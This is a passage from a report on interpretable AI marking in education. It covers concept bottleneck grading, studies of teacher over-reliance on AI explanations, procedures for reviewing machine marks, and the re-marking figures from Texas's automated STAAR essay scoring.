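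The simple table loses some information. It gives this student a 38% risk, while the unrounded regression gives 43%. A student with 79% attendance gets two points and one with 80% gets none. The table also can't show that low attendance is worse when quiz marks are low too, unless the college adds a row for having both. The college can use the checks on precision and calibration described earlier to see whether these losses matter.

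Staff can follow the arithmetic only if the college publishes the table. They still have to ask whether it treats groups fairly and whether raising attendance would help the student.

### Why essays are harder

A points table needs facts that someone has already measured. The quality of an essay depends partly on whether the evidence supports the claim, which no register records.

Project Essay Grade, the marker from the 1960s, avoided the problem by using features that a computer could count. LanguageCert, a provider of language tests, describes it as a regression that related human scores to measures such as sentence length, word count and punctuation. A teacher could follow every step of such a model and see that none involved the essay's argument, but inspecting the model would not fix this weakness.

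One could reply to Rudin that marking written work may need features that no simple model can extract from the text. Her claim of equal accuracy concerned structured data with meaningful features, and for images she recommended building interpretable steps into the network itself. Designers can do the same with text by having a network extract features from the essay and a simple formula calculate the mark from them.

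### Marks calculated from named elements

In a concept bottleneck model, a network rates a few named elements, and the model calculates the final result from those ratings alone. Suppose the history tool rates four elements of an essay from 0 to 4 and counts the use of evidence twice:

mark = thesis + 2 × evidence + structure + language

| Element | Weight | Tool's rating | Points | Teacher's rating | Points |
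|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Use of evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | **3** | **6** |
| Structure | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **11** | | **13** |

The teacher reads the essay, finds that the middle section does weigh its sources, and raises the rating for evidence from 2 to 3. The mark rises by exactly two points, which takes the student over the 12 needed for the advanced course.

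With an ordinary marking tool, the teacher could rewrite the comment about evidence without changing the mark, because the mark doesn't depend on the comment. Here the formula uses only the ratings, so they accurately explain the last step. The school can also compare the tool's ratings with teachers' ratings for each element to see where the tool's errors come from.

### How well REC-CBM marks

In *REC-CBM*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck for written answers and tested it on three public datasets: short answers in computer science, essays, and reading-comprehension answers from MOCHA, which was originally meant for evaluating machine-written answers. The model rated seven or eight elements of each response, such as factual correctness or clarity of thesis.

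The researchers built versions of REC-CBM on five pretrained language models and compared each with the same model trained to predict the grade directly. REC-CBM gave the exact grade more often in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, the model that did best with it:

| | Short answers | Essays | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the dataset | 2,273 | 17,292 | 31,069 |
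| Exact grade, RoBERTa alone | 71.5% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Exact grade, standard bottleneck | 73.7% | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Exact grade, REC-CBM | 74.6% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Element ratings that matched the reference, REC-CBM | 73.5% | 63.8% | 76.3% |

These results suggest that making marking inspectable need not reduce accuracy, as Rudin would predict. The gains are small. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, so the 3.1-percentage-point gain on short answers is about seven answers out of 227. All five language models date from before 2021, and the others in the comparison were fairly small models that received prompts without further training. A large commercial model might do better than any of them.

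More than a third of the essays still got the wrong grade on a six-level scale. The paper doesn't report how far off those grades were, so a school couldn't tell from it how many errors were serious. On average, about three of an essay's eight element ratings also differed from the reference.

None of the datasets came with ratings for separate elements, so OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated proposed reference ratings, which three experts reviewed. This is a weakness because the experts may have accepted ratings they would not have given themselves, as teachers may when they see a tool's mark before giving their own.

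### What happened when researchers corrected the ratings

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a teacher's corrections would improve the grades by replacing some of the model's ratings with the reference ratings. No teachers took part. The researchers also put in wrong ratings to check that the grade depended on the ratings.

| | Short answers | Essays | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade, no changes | 70% | 64% | 72% |
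| With reference ratings | 75% (two elements replaced) | about 70% (eight) | about 75% (four) |
| With wrong ratings | 27.5% (four) | about 30% (eight) | about 28% (seven) |

The steep fall with wrong ratings shows that the ratings drive the grade, and there is no such guarantee with a written rationale. The gains from correct ratings were much smaller. The starting figure for reading comprehension is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where no version of REC-CBM scored above 64.2% on that dataset.

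The essay result should worry a school more. Even with all eight reference ratings, about 30% of the essays got the wrong grade. Part of the reason is that the final stage learned from the model's own imperfect ratings, so it discounts every rating it receives. The eight elements may also leave out something the original markers considered, since those markers gave each essay one overall grade and the experts chose the elements afterwards.

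The researchers replaced the ratings the model was most confident about. A teacher would be more likely to correct ratings that looked wrong, so the benefit in a classroom could be larger or smaller.

REC-CBM's arithmetic is also more complicated than that in the history example. The model adjusts each rating based on the others, calculates a score for every possible grade and picks the grade with the highest score. Correcting one rating therefore may or may not change the grade. A school that wants teachers to know in advance how a correction will affect the grade should ask for a plain weighted sum.

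Even so, the breakdown can show a teacher something to challenge. For one answer to the question "What is a linked list?", the model gave 4, the same grade as the human marker. Relevance added 0.75 to the score for that grade and clarity 0.65, while factual correctness added only 0.35. A computer science teacher might reasonably object that factual correctness should count for more. To find out why the answer didn't get a 5, the teacher would also need the breakdown for that grade.

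### What remains hidden

The formula in the history example is open, but a neural network still produces the rating of 2 for evidence. The teacher can overrule that rating without knowing how the network arrived at it. REC-CBM highlights the words that most influence each rating, which helps a teacher find the relevant passage but doesn't show why the passage earned a 2. The deletion tests from the previous section apply to each rating as they do to a whole mark.

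A model that scores several named criteria may not judge them separately. When Huang and colleagues intervened on the directions representing different rubric criteria inside language models, each direction raised the score by almost the same amount. In REC-CBM's reference ratings for short answers, coverage of key ideas and depth of understanding had a correlation of 0.89. Training on such ratings does little to make a network distinguish the two, so a teacher who finds an error in one should check the other.

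A rating can also carry information about something other than the element it is named for, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose the history tool shows whole numbers but calculates the mark from decimals. Two essays both show a 2 for evidence, but the unrounded ratings are 2.4 for the long essay and 1.8 for the short one. Because evidence counts twice, the long essay gets 1.2 more points. If the decimals actually follow length, the tool is rewarding length as if it were evidence, and the displayed ratings don't show this.

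Leakage is more likely when a developer trains the network to predict the ratings and the final mark together, because any extra information about the mark in the ratings then improves the prediction. REC-CBM's developers trained the rating stage first and froze it before they fitted the grading stage, so the ratings weren't adjusted to improve the mark. But the grading stage still receives unrounded ratings. In the linked-list answer, fluency was 2.907 and factual correctness 2.752, and both are displayed as 3. The paper doesn't report how accurate the grades would be with rounded ratings.

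A school can look for leakage by collecting essays with identical displayed ratings and comparing their marks. If the marks differ, something other than the displayed ratings is affecting them, and the school can check whether longer essays get higher marks. It can also ask the supplier to calculate every mark from the rounded ratings. If accuracy falls sharply, the decimals contained information that the teacher couldn't see.

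### The Duolingo English Test

Another way to contain an opaque model is to limit how much of the score it can affect. The Duolingo English Test, an online test that many university applicants take to show their level of English, divides writing ability into several parts. A feature from a language model can affect the total score only through the part it belongs to.

Nitin Madnani, Phoebe Mulcaire and Danwei Cai explain the reasons for this design in *Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test*, a 2026 report from Duolingo, the test's developer, which Huang and colleagues summarise. The report argues that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability", because it is much harder to find out why such a system gave a particular score. When each part has its own place in the formula, the company can measure and explain what that part contributed. This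 argument is about control and doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

In the history example, if a language model rated only the use of evidence and other methods rated the rest, the model could account for at most 8 of the 20 marks, so even a complete failure could not turn a 20 into a zero. But if it rated evidence two levels too low, the student would lose four marks, enough to count as a serious error under the school's requirements.

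The limit also doesn't control which features of an essay affect the model's rating. A model that rates coherence may give lower ratings to essays with poor grammar. The student would then lose marks for the same errors under both grammar and coherence. The school can check for this by repeating the spelling test from the previous section with grammar errors instead of spelling errors.

Some abilities may be hard to fit into such a design. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, compared the Duolingo test with the TOEFL iBT, which has longer reading passages and requires students to combine information from several texts. She argues that relying on automatically generated and scored questions limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. ETS, which published her report, owns the TOEFL and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, as Duolingo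 does in its own account. Her concern still applies to schools. A history department that chose only elements its software could rate reliably might end up with no element for originality.

### A small model that explains itself

In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a language model with about two billion parameters to give an estimate about a student, explain it in words and recommend a decision. The model runs offline on an ordinary laptop, so student records never have to leave the machine.

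To create the training data, the researchers fitted a conventional opaque model and broke each of its estimates into parts. In their illustration, a student's 0.31 probability of enrolling in college consists of an average of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong mathematics results, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus 0.01 that the breakdown doesn't explain. Unlike SHAP, this method lists the joint effect of two facts separately and reports the unexplained remainder. A larger language model then turned the breakdowns into text, and the small model learned to produce similar text from a student's record.

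Pan and colleagues then checked the small model's explanations against the breakdowns, for example by testing whether the facts it cited were influential. Such checks are necessary because language models can misreport a factor's effect. In an audit of credit scoring that they cite, language models sometimes said a factor lowered a score when it raised it, or the reverse. They applied their method to a national survey of American students to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses raised each student's chance of going to a four-year college. There, 98.8% of the explanations passed the checks, and none contained invented figures.

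This doesn't make the model interpretable in Rudin's sense, because both the original model and the small one are opaque. The check compares the explanation with a breakdown of the original model's estimate and doesn't trace how the small model reached its answer.

The explanations also depend on the quality of the original estimates. In simulations where the researchers knew the true effects, the small model reproduced them closely (a correlation above 0.90) if it had learned from correct estimates. When it learned from a realistic model, almost all the remaining error came from that model, but the explanations were just as fluent. With real students, nobody can check an individual estimate, because each student either took the advanced course or didn't, and only that one outcome can be observed.

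The small model also tended to recommend one decision to nearly everyone when that decision was much more common than the other in the simulations. Such a model can be right about most students but wrong about every student who needs different advice, just as a warning system that predicts a pass for everyone misses every student who will fail.

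## What happens when educators check outputs with explanations

Teachers who review a system's outputs need to notice the wrong ones. An explanation can interest them or give them teaching ideas without helping them spot errors.

### Which explanation do educators trust?

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy and colleagues showed university educators three explanations of how a neural network told students who would pass a course from students who would fail. Two came from LIME and SHAP. The third was a decoy, which the researchers made by taking another method's output and switching some signs of success into signs of failure. The educators saw only the labels M1, M2 and M3, and did not know that one explanation was false. After five pilot interviews, 21 educators each chose the explanation they trusted most for two courses:

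| Course | SHAP | LIME | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **13** | **12** |

If the educators had chosen at random, the decoy would have received about 14 of the 42 choices. Only three of the 21 chose the same method for both courses. Nine of 11 agreed on LIME for geomatics, so the educators weren't simply guessing, but whatever persuaded them did not reliably indicate a true explanation.

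Swamy and colleagues suggest that the educators trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. The evidence for this is weak. Before seeing the charts, the educators picked the behaviours they expected to separate passing from failing students, and these picks matched the explanation they later trusted in only about 26% of cases.

Most of the educators still found the results useful. The paper reports that 85.71% of them, or 18 of the 21, came up with at least one way to improve a course. The later thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, gives the share as "over 75%" in its outline and "over 85%" in its chapter on the study. The paper's figure is safer to use because it matches a whole number of interviews.

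Educators commonly suggested reordering the material, spreading quiz questions more evenly over the course and shortening the videos. Nobody tested whether these changes would help students. They are sensible ideas for many courses, so an educator could arrive at them even from a false chart. A false chart does little harm in a discussion of next year's syllabus, but an adviser with one flagged student needs to know whether that flag is right.

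### Tutors and an AI that was wrong one time in five

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured whether explanations help people catch errors. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants from Prolific, a recruitment site for studies. Everyone first completed a short training module on effective praise, which is specific and credits effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether tutors' short messages of praise to a student who had solved a mathematics problem were effective.

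Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five conditions. In one condition they had no help. In the others they saw a label from GPT-4, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted key words in the message, or both. The researchers selected the messages so that 16 of the 20 labels were right.

The table gives the tutors' results:

| What the tutors saw | Correct judgements | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Seconds per message |
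|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% | 6.7 |
| Label only | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 |
| Label and written reasons | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7% | 65.4% | 20.2% | 11.1 |
| Label, reasons and highlighting | 72.9% | 71.8% | 16.0% | 11.9 |

In the rows where tutors saw a label, the third column measures over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong), and the fourth measures under-reliance (rejecting its output when it is right). The first row shows how tutors did on the same kinds of messages without help. They got about half of the messages the AI had mislabeled wrong on their own, so these were hard cases. Seeing the AI's wrong label raised their error rate by another 14 percentage points.

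Across both groups of participants, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlighting had no clear effect on either. Neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both made the task take longer.

The written reasons made tutors agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Tutors caught about a third of its errors when they saw only the label, and a quarter when they also saw reasons. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly because they also accepted more of the correct labels, which outnumbered the wrong ones four to one. If these rates stayed the same, written reasons would lower the tutors' accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 64% of the time.

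Both groups would have been more accurate in every condition if they had accepted all the AI's labels, 80% of which were right. With written reasons, the average tutor corrected one of the four wrong labels but changed two or three of the 16 right ones to wrong.

The lay participants followed the AI more than the tutors did. With both kinds of explanation, they went along with 84% of the wrong labels and rejected only 8% of the right ones, and their accuracy was 77%. Expertise may not be the reason for the difference, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a contrast between experts and novices. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the lay participants, and they were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

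Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). In their experiment, people classified reviews and answered questions from law-school admission tests with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the results of people and AI working together.

### How far the tutors' task resembles marking

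The tutors compared a piece of writing with stated criteria, as a marker does with a rubric. The correct answers were also human judgements, made by two experienced tutors who sometimes disagreed (kappa of 0.76). Deciding whether a short answer earns its one point is a very similar task.

Marking a history essay differs in ways that could change the results. The essay takes minutes to read, the mark can be anything from 0 to 20, and a history teacher should know far more about the subject than a lay participant. The tutors also had no real student to think about. A teacher may check more carefully knowing that a wrong mark could keep someone out of the advanced course, or less carefully when marking the last of 60 essays late at night.

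The experiment's design could also have affected over-reliance. The first five labels in each condition were always right, so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI. Each participant then saw only four wrong labels per condition, so a single decision changed that person's over-reliance by 25 percentage points. The averages are more stable, but they come from one task and one model.

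Errors will usually be much rarer in a marking tool that a school has approved, which could make them harder to catch. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A teacher who has agreed with the last 50 marks may also stop expecting a mistake, although reading an essay isn't a visual search.

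### Eighty-two answers in 20 minutes

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people check machine marking. They ran four workshops with 12 participants, six from computer science and six from psychology, all of whom had marked student work before. Each participant received 41 printed answers to each of two exercises, with a sample solution and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the marking, less than 15 seconds per answer.

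All four groups began by marking the answers again and comparing their points with the AI's. They soon realized they couldn't finish. One participant explained, "You still had to read everything." Many felt frustrated or unsupported, and some felt the AI had given them extra work.

The participants then thought of ways to choose which answers to check. Some would look at answers with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others preferred answers from students just below the pass mark, or answers that were easiest or most fun to read. The choice also affected how they felt. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students, while another who tried to save students from failing unfairly enjoyed the task more.

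Faas and colleagues treat the re-marking as a sign that participants had misunderstood their role. Two groups designed screens without an "accept" button for each answer so that reviewers would not feel obliged to mark everything. But the researchers did not count the errors participants found, so the study can't show that a quicker method works better. Re-marking may be the only way to tell whether an answer deserves its points. A screen without an "accept" button also leaves no record of which answers someone has read.

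The paper cites four conditions that Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out for effective oversight. They can be applied to the history teacher:

- **Power to intervene.** The teacher can change the mark before the student or the head of department sees it.
- **Knowledge.** The teacher has read the essay, knows the rubric and knows what kinds of mistakes the tool makes.
- **Self-control.** The teacher is alert enough to make a real decision about each essay.
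- **Motivation.** The teacher wants to find errors and won't get into trouble for changing marks.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer must meet all four conditions. The people in the workshops knew the subject and many felt responsible for the students, but with 15 seconds per answer they could not learn what they needed to know. An explanation may add to a teacher's knowledge, but it can't supply the other three conditions. A school that names the teacher as the human overseer, as the EU AI Act will require for marking tools, has not met the conditions if the teacher has no time to read.

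### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to help, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) offers a reason. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. If checking the answer with the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem alone, people will either do the work themselves or trust the AI.

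A maze is an example of a problem where an explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check. Finding the way out may take minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check is complete, because any line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is a correct answer.

The argument fits the results of the praise experiment. Tutors needed about seven seconds to judge a message on their own and ten when they also had to read the AI's reasons, so the reasons could not have made checking cheaper. An essay leaves more room for savings because it takes much longer to read. How much an explanation saves depends on what it lets the teacher check:

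| Explanation | What the teacher can check quickly | What still takes work |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted line from the essay | Whether the line is there and has the fault described | Whether the whole essay deserves the mark |
| A SHAP bar chart for a risk score | Whether the attendance and quiz figures are correct | Whether the student will fail |
| "98% likely to be AI-generated" | Nothing | Everything |

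The quoted line is the most useful of the three. If the tool quotes a sentence from the conclusion as a new claim, the history teacher can find it in seconds and search the rest of the essay for the same point. But a quotation can only show that something is present. If the comment is "the essay never considers the opposing view", the teacher has to read the whole essay to check it. A teacher who has confirmed three accurate quotations may also mistakenly feel that they have confirmed the mark.

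The bar chart can help the adviser find a mistake in the attendance register. If the figures are right, the chart does not help the adviser judge whether the prediction is right, because the outcome has not happened yet. The adviser will learn more by talking to the student.

The cheating probability gives the panel nothing to check, unlike a matching source or an invented reference.

Fok and Weld's argument holds for accepting or rejecting a single output, but explanations have other uses. A developer can use them to find out that a model relies on irrelevant text, even if that doesn't settle whether any one score is right. A student may also need them to know what to challenge.

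### Studies in which explanations helped

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 participants solve mazes with help from an AI. Across five studies, they varied the difficulty of the mazes and the explanations, and how much people could earn. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed wrong answers less often than when they saw the answer alone. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people decide whether checking is worth the effort.

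The wording of an explanation can also matter. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had people judge whether statements gave logically valid reasons for their claims. People did better when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them what was wrong. A marking tool could try asking, "Does the second paragraph give evidence for its claim?" and leave the teacher to answer. The teacher would then know where to look but would have no verdict to agree with.

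Chen and colleagues also review research on images, where causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. Misleading visual cues persuaded people more than errors in text did, and people became more suspicious when the visual and written explanations contradicted each other. This suggests that teachers using a marking tool should look more closely when the highlighted passage doesn't support the comment beside it.

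These successes came from tasks with a definite answer, such as finding a route through a maze or judging whether an argument is valid, whereas a mark of 11 can't be proved correct in the same way. Explanations are more likely to help with the parts of marking that do have definite answers, such as whether a date is correct, a calculation follows or the essay cites a source.

### Teachers in their own classrooms

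Laboratory studies can't show how teachers fit checking into a working week. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington State who used the platform Colleague AI for real assignments. Students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work. In more than three-quarters of the classrooms, the AI graded over 80% of the submissions, and teachers then returned their own grades and comments.

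The teachers generally valued the comments more than the scores. One reported that the tool had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the assessment was worth 10 points. Others said it "took points off for things not in the rubric". Of the 13 teachers who completed a survey, 57% found the feedback clear and useful, 24% found it vague or unhelpful and 18% found it incorrect or misleading.

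A wrong total or a deduction outside the rubric is easy to spot without rereading the student's work. Tian and colleagues did not measure how many less obvious errors the teachers missed, so their study shows that teachers catch some mistakes, but not what share. The teachers had also volunteered, and may have been more interested in AI than other teachers.

Checking sometimes used up the time the tool had saved. A mathematics teacher said the tool's comments were useful only if they matched how the teacher would have responded, because otherwise the teacher had to redo the work. When a science teacher asked students whether AI could grade all their work, they said no because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions. They did like the idea of an AI grade as a check before they submitted.

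### Training for educators

Teachers often start checking AI outputs with no experience of doing so. *AI as a Teaching Partner*, a wider report on the same pilot, found that nearly all of the 21 teachers felt experienced at designing lessons and giving feedback, but 57% had never used AI for grading or feedback. Teachers with more experience of AI in teaching were more likely to refine the AI's comments, though this doesn't show that they caught more errors. The finding rests largely on the teachers' own reports, and four of the report's nine authors work for the platform's developer.

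Telling staff that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to stop them from following its faulty advice. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on how people use automation, much of it in aviation. It concluded that both experts and beginners follow faulty automated advice, and that training and instructions do not prevent this.

Practice with real failures may still reduce the problem. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the system fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. A school can apply this by using essays from its own audit. Teachers would mark five essays that the tool got badly wrong and five that it got right, compare their marks with the tool's, and discuss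 which signs would have revealed the errors. Without the essays it got right, the session may just teach teachers to distrust the tool.

### A procedure for reviewing marks

The evidence suggests a procedure in which teachers form their own view before they see the tool's:

1. Work out how many essays the teachers have time to read properly, and choose them partly at random and partly from near the grade boundary.
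2. Have the teacher read each essay and record a mark without seeing the tool's mark or comments.
3. Show the teacher the tool's output, and have the teacher record a final mark.
4. Include some essays with a known mark for which the tool's displayed mark is deliberately wrong.
5. Keep a record of every case in which the teacher's final mark differs from the tool's, with the reason.

Suppose a history department has 120 essays, and reading and marking each one takes eight minutes. Marking them all would take 16 hours, but the teachers have nine. They could read 30 essays chosen at random, another 20 from near the boundary and ten with planted errors. That takes eight hours and leaves an hour for comparing marks and keeping records. Nobody would read the other 70 essays, and the school should say so openly. If the random sample contains a serious error, the department should find the time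 to read the rest. The workshops show what happens when the number of answers to check is set before the time for checking them, although they did not test a longer time limit.

**Judging first.** Examiners in systems such as Estonia's already mark without seeing each other's marks, so the first half of this step is familiar. The best-known evidence that judging first reduces over-reliance on AI comes from another field. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. They tested three ways of making people think before relying on the AI, one of which was to have them decide before seeing its suggestion. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most. Teachers may also dislike the extra step, which is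 another reason to use it on a sample.

A school can test whether teachers reject a wrong mark from a machine by planting essays with wrong marks among those they check. Airports use a similar method to test security staff, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Exam boards in England insert answers with agreed marks into examiners' on-screen work to check how accurately they mark. The school's planted essays should come from earlier years and carry invented names, so that no current student can receive a false mark. Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not which essays contain them.

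If teachers correct four of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 12% to 74%. If they correct 16 of 40, pooled across several departments, the range narrows to between 25% and 57%. The planted marks should be wrong by realistic amounts, such as four points, because anyone would notice a zero for a good essay. If teachers normally see the tool's mark before they read the student's work, the school should also plant errors in that everyday marking, where teachers may catch fewer.

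**Overrides.** The number of changed marks means little without the planted errors, because a department that changes 3% of the marks may have an excellent tool or inattentive teachers. To learn whether the changes are improvements, the department can have another teacher mark a sample of the disputed essays without seeing either mark. The reviewers are under-relying on the tool if this teacher mostly agrees with it, and over-relying on it if they leave most of the planted errors uncorrected. A department can have both problems, as the tutors did. The record needs a space for reasons because a teacher may know something that the tool doesn't, as the advisers at Georgia State did.

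The record also shows how often teachers change their first mark towards the tool's. If a teacher gives an essay 13, sees the tool's 11 with a persuasive explanation, and settles on 11, the department should ask what in the essay justified the change. "I missed that the second source contradicts the argument" is a reason a colleague can check. If the teacher can point only to the tool's comment, the first mark should stand until someone else has read the essay.

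## Appeals, re-marking and monitoring after deployment

Some wrong marks will reach students even when teachers review them carefully. An appeal can correct one student's mark, but the number of successful appeals doesn't show how many wrong marks remain. The reading tests in STAAR, the Texas state assessments, illustrate the problem.

### How Texas marks written answers

Each reading test includes one essay and two short answers. A marker can give an essay up to three points for ideas and two for the conventions of English. The state adds two markers' scores or doubles an expert's score, so the total is out of 10. An essay that gets zero for ideas also gets zero for conventions.

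Texas began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine learns from students' field-test answers that people have marked. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency had collected 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. The agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

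The engine measures features of the writing, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. For each part of an essay's score, one model predicts the first human marker's points, another predicts the second marker's, and the engine combines the two predictions. A few days after the spring 2024 tests ended, the contractor retrained the engine on that spring's human-marked answers and rescored every answer.

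In Texas, people mark at least a quarter of the answers. According to the Texas Education Agency, people marked 29% of the essays in spring 2024, more than half of them because the scoring engine's confidence in its score was low.

The agency publishes its rubrics, scoring guides and figures for how closely the engine's scores match human scores on each question. Its technical report lists the kinds of features the engine uses but not their weights, so a family can't recalculate a score.

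### What the re-marking figures show

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to re-mark the test. The re-mark can raise the score but can't lower it. The table combines reading-test figures from KSAT, a San Antonio television station, and the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
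|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | over 13,300 | 21% |

The 2024 total may not be comparable with the others. Dallas alone reported requesting reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the total for the whole state. One count may be of single answers and the other of whole tests, or the two may cover different subjects.

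Districts chose which tests to send for re-marking, so the 21% is not the error rate of STAAR scoring. KSAT also reports that fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed. That isn't an error rate either, because districts requested re-marks for only about 2% of the 3.2 million students, and nobody knows how many of the other scores a re-mark would have raised.

A higher score on re-marking may also reflect ordinary disagreement between markers. In the random sample of essays that people marked in spring 2024, the engine's points for ideas matched the human points exactly on only 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade. On average, the engine marked about as generously as people did. If half of its mismatches were below the human points, having people re-mark randomly chosen essays would have raised the points for ideas on roughly a fifth to a quarter of them.

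About the same share of requests succeeded in 2026, even though districts could pick the tests whose scores they thought most likely to rise. Many seem to have picked tests by how close the student was to the next performance level. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), Northside's district says it used a model to identify campuses and then sent 60 tests from one of them. Three students reached a higher level. Somerset sent four tests, and three scores rose. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent 597 tests, and scores changed on 29% of those from grades 3 to 8 but only 8% of those from high school English. These rates reflect how each district chose its tests as well as how accurate the original scores were.

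In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent for re-marking came back with higher scores, which is harder to attribute to ordinary disagreement. In Dallas, 85% of about 450 third-grade tests received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of 10. The rule about zeros may explain some of the large gains. Raising the ideas score from zero to one rubric point can raise the total from 0 to as much as 6, because the essay can then earn points for conventions too. Texas would need to re-mark a random sample of third-grade essays to find out whether the original scores were too low across the grade or mainly in the tests that districts sent.

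### Did computers or people make more mistakes?

Computers had originally given 58% of the reading scores that rose in 2026, and people had given 42%. But computers had given about three-quarters of all the scores, so scores given by people rose about twice as often. Blaze Media's *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026) took the 58% to be AI's share of the errors and suggested that removing AI might reduce them, but the higher rate for human scores doesn't support that suggestion.

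Human markers get many of the hardest essays, so this doesn't show that they are worse markers. In a comparison the agency made in spring 2024, pairs of human markers gave the same score 12 percentage points less often, on average, on low-confidence essays than on the random sample. A re-mark by another person would probably change more of the scores on low-confidence essays too.

Suppose a state has 1,000 essays. A re-mark raises 10% of the scores on easy essays and 30% on hard ones, regardless of who marked them first:

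| First marker | Essays | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| Engine, easy essays | 750 | 75 |
| People, easy essays | 100 | 10 |
| People, hard essays | 150 | 45 |

The engine gave 75 of the 130 scores that rose, or 58%, and people gave the other 42%. This matches the split in Texas, even though the engine and people are equally accurate on any given essay. The split could also be the same if the engine were worse than people but districts were less likely to challenge its scores. The published split doesn't show how many requests concerned engine scores and how many concerned scores given by people.

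A random blind re-mark could settle the question:

1. Draw 8,000 essays from the random sample that Texas already sends to people, so that each essay has both an engine score and a human score.
2. Hide both scores, and mix in some essays whose scores districts have challenged, without identifying them.
3. Have two experienced markers score every essay separately, and ask a third to settle any disagreement.
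4. Count how often the engine's score and the original human score were at least two points too high or too low.
5. Report the results by grade and student group, and separately for essays that the engine would normally have scored alone. Leave the challenged essays out of these figures.

The engine and the original markers scored the same essays, so neither had an easier set. If the engine was at least two points off on 5% of the essays and the markers on 4%, a sample of 8,000 would be large enough to show a real difference, but 2,000 might not be. Having each of the 8,000 essays read twice would cost $800,000 at $50 per reading, the state's charge for a re-mark. The agency estimates that having people score everything would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

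The experienced markers might still favour the original human scores, because they share the same training as the original markers. The study can show which scores are closer to careful human judgement, but it can't provide a standard independent of human markers.

Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals raised a similar point in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), after a group of districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings for 2024. The court said that a re-mark shows whether the engine and a human marker agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" It ruled against the districts, which had presented no expert witness to challenge the state's experts on automated scoring. The districts also sought data on re-marking requests from 2021 to 2024. A dissenting judge would have allowed limited disclosure before the courts decided whether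 to dismiss the case, but the majority refused. Publishing the results of a random blind re-mark would give outsiders evidence they can't produce themselves.

### Who gets a second reading

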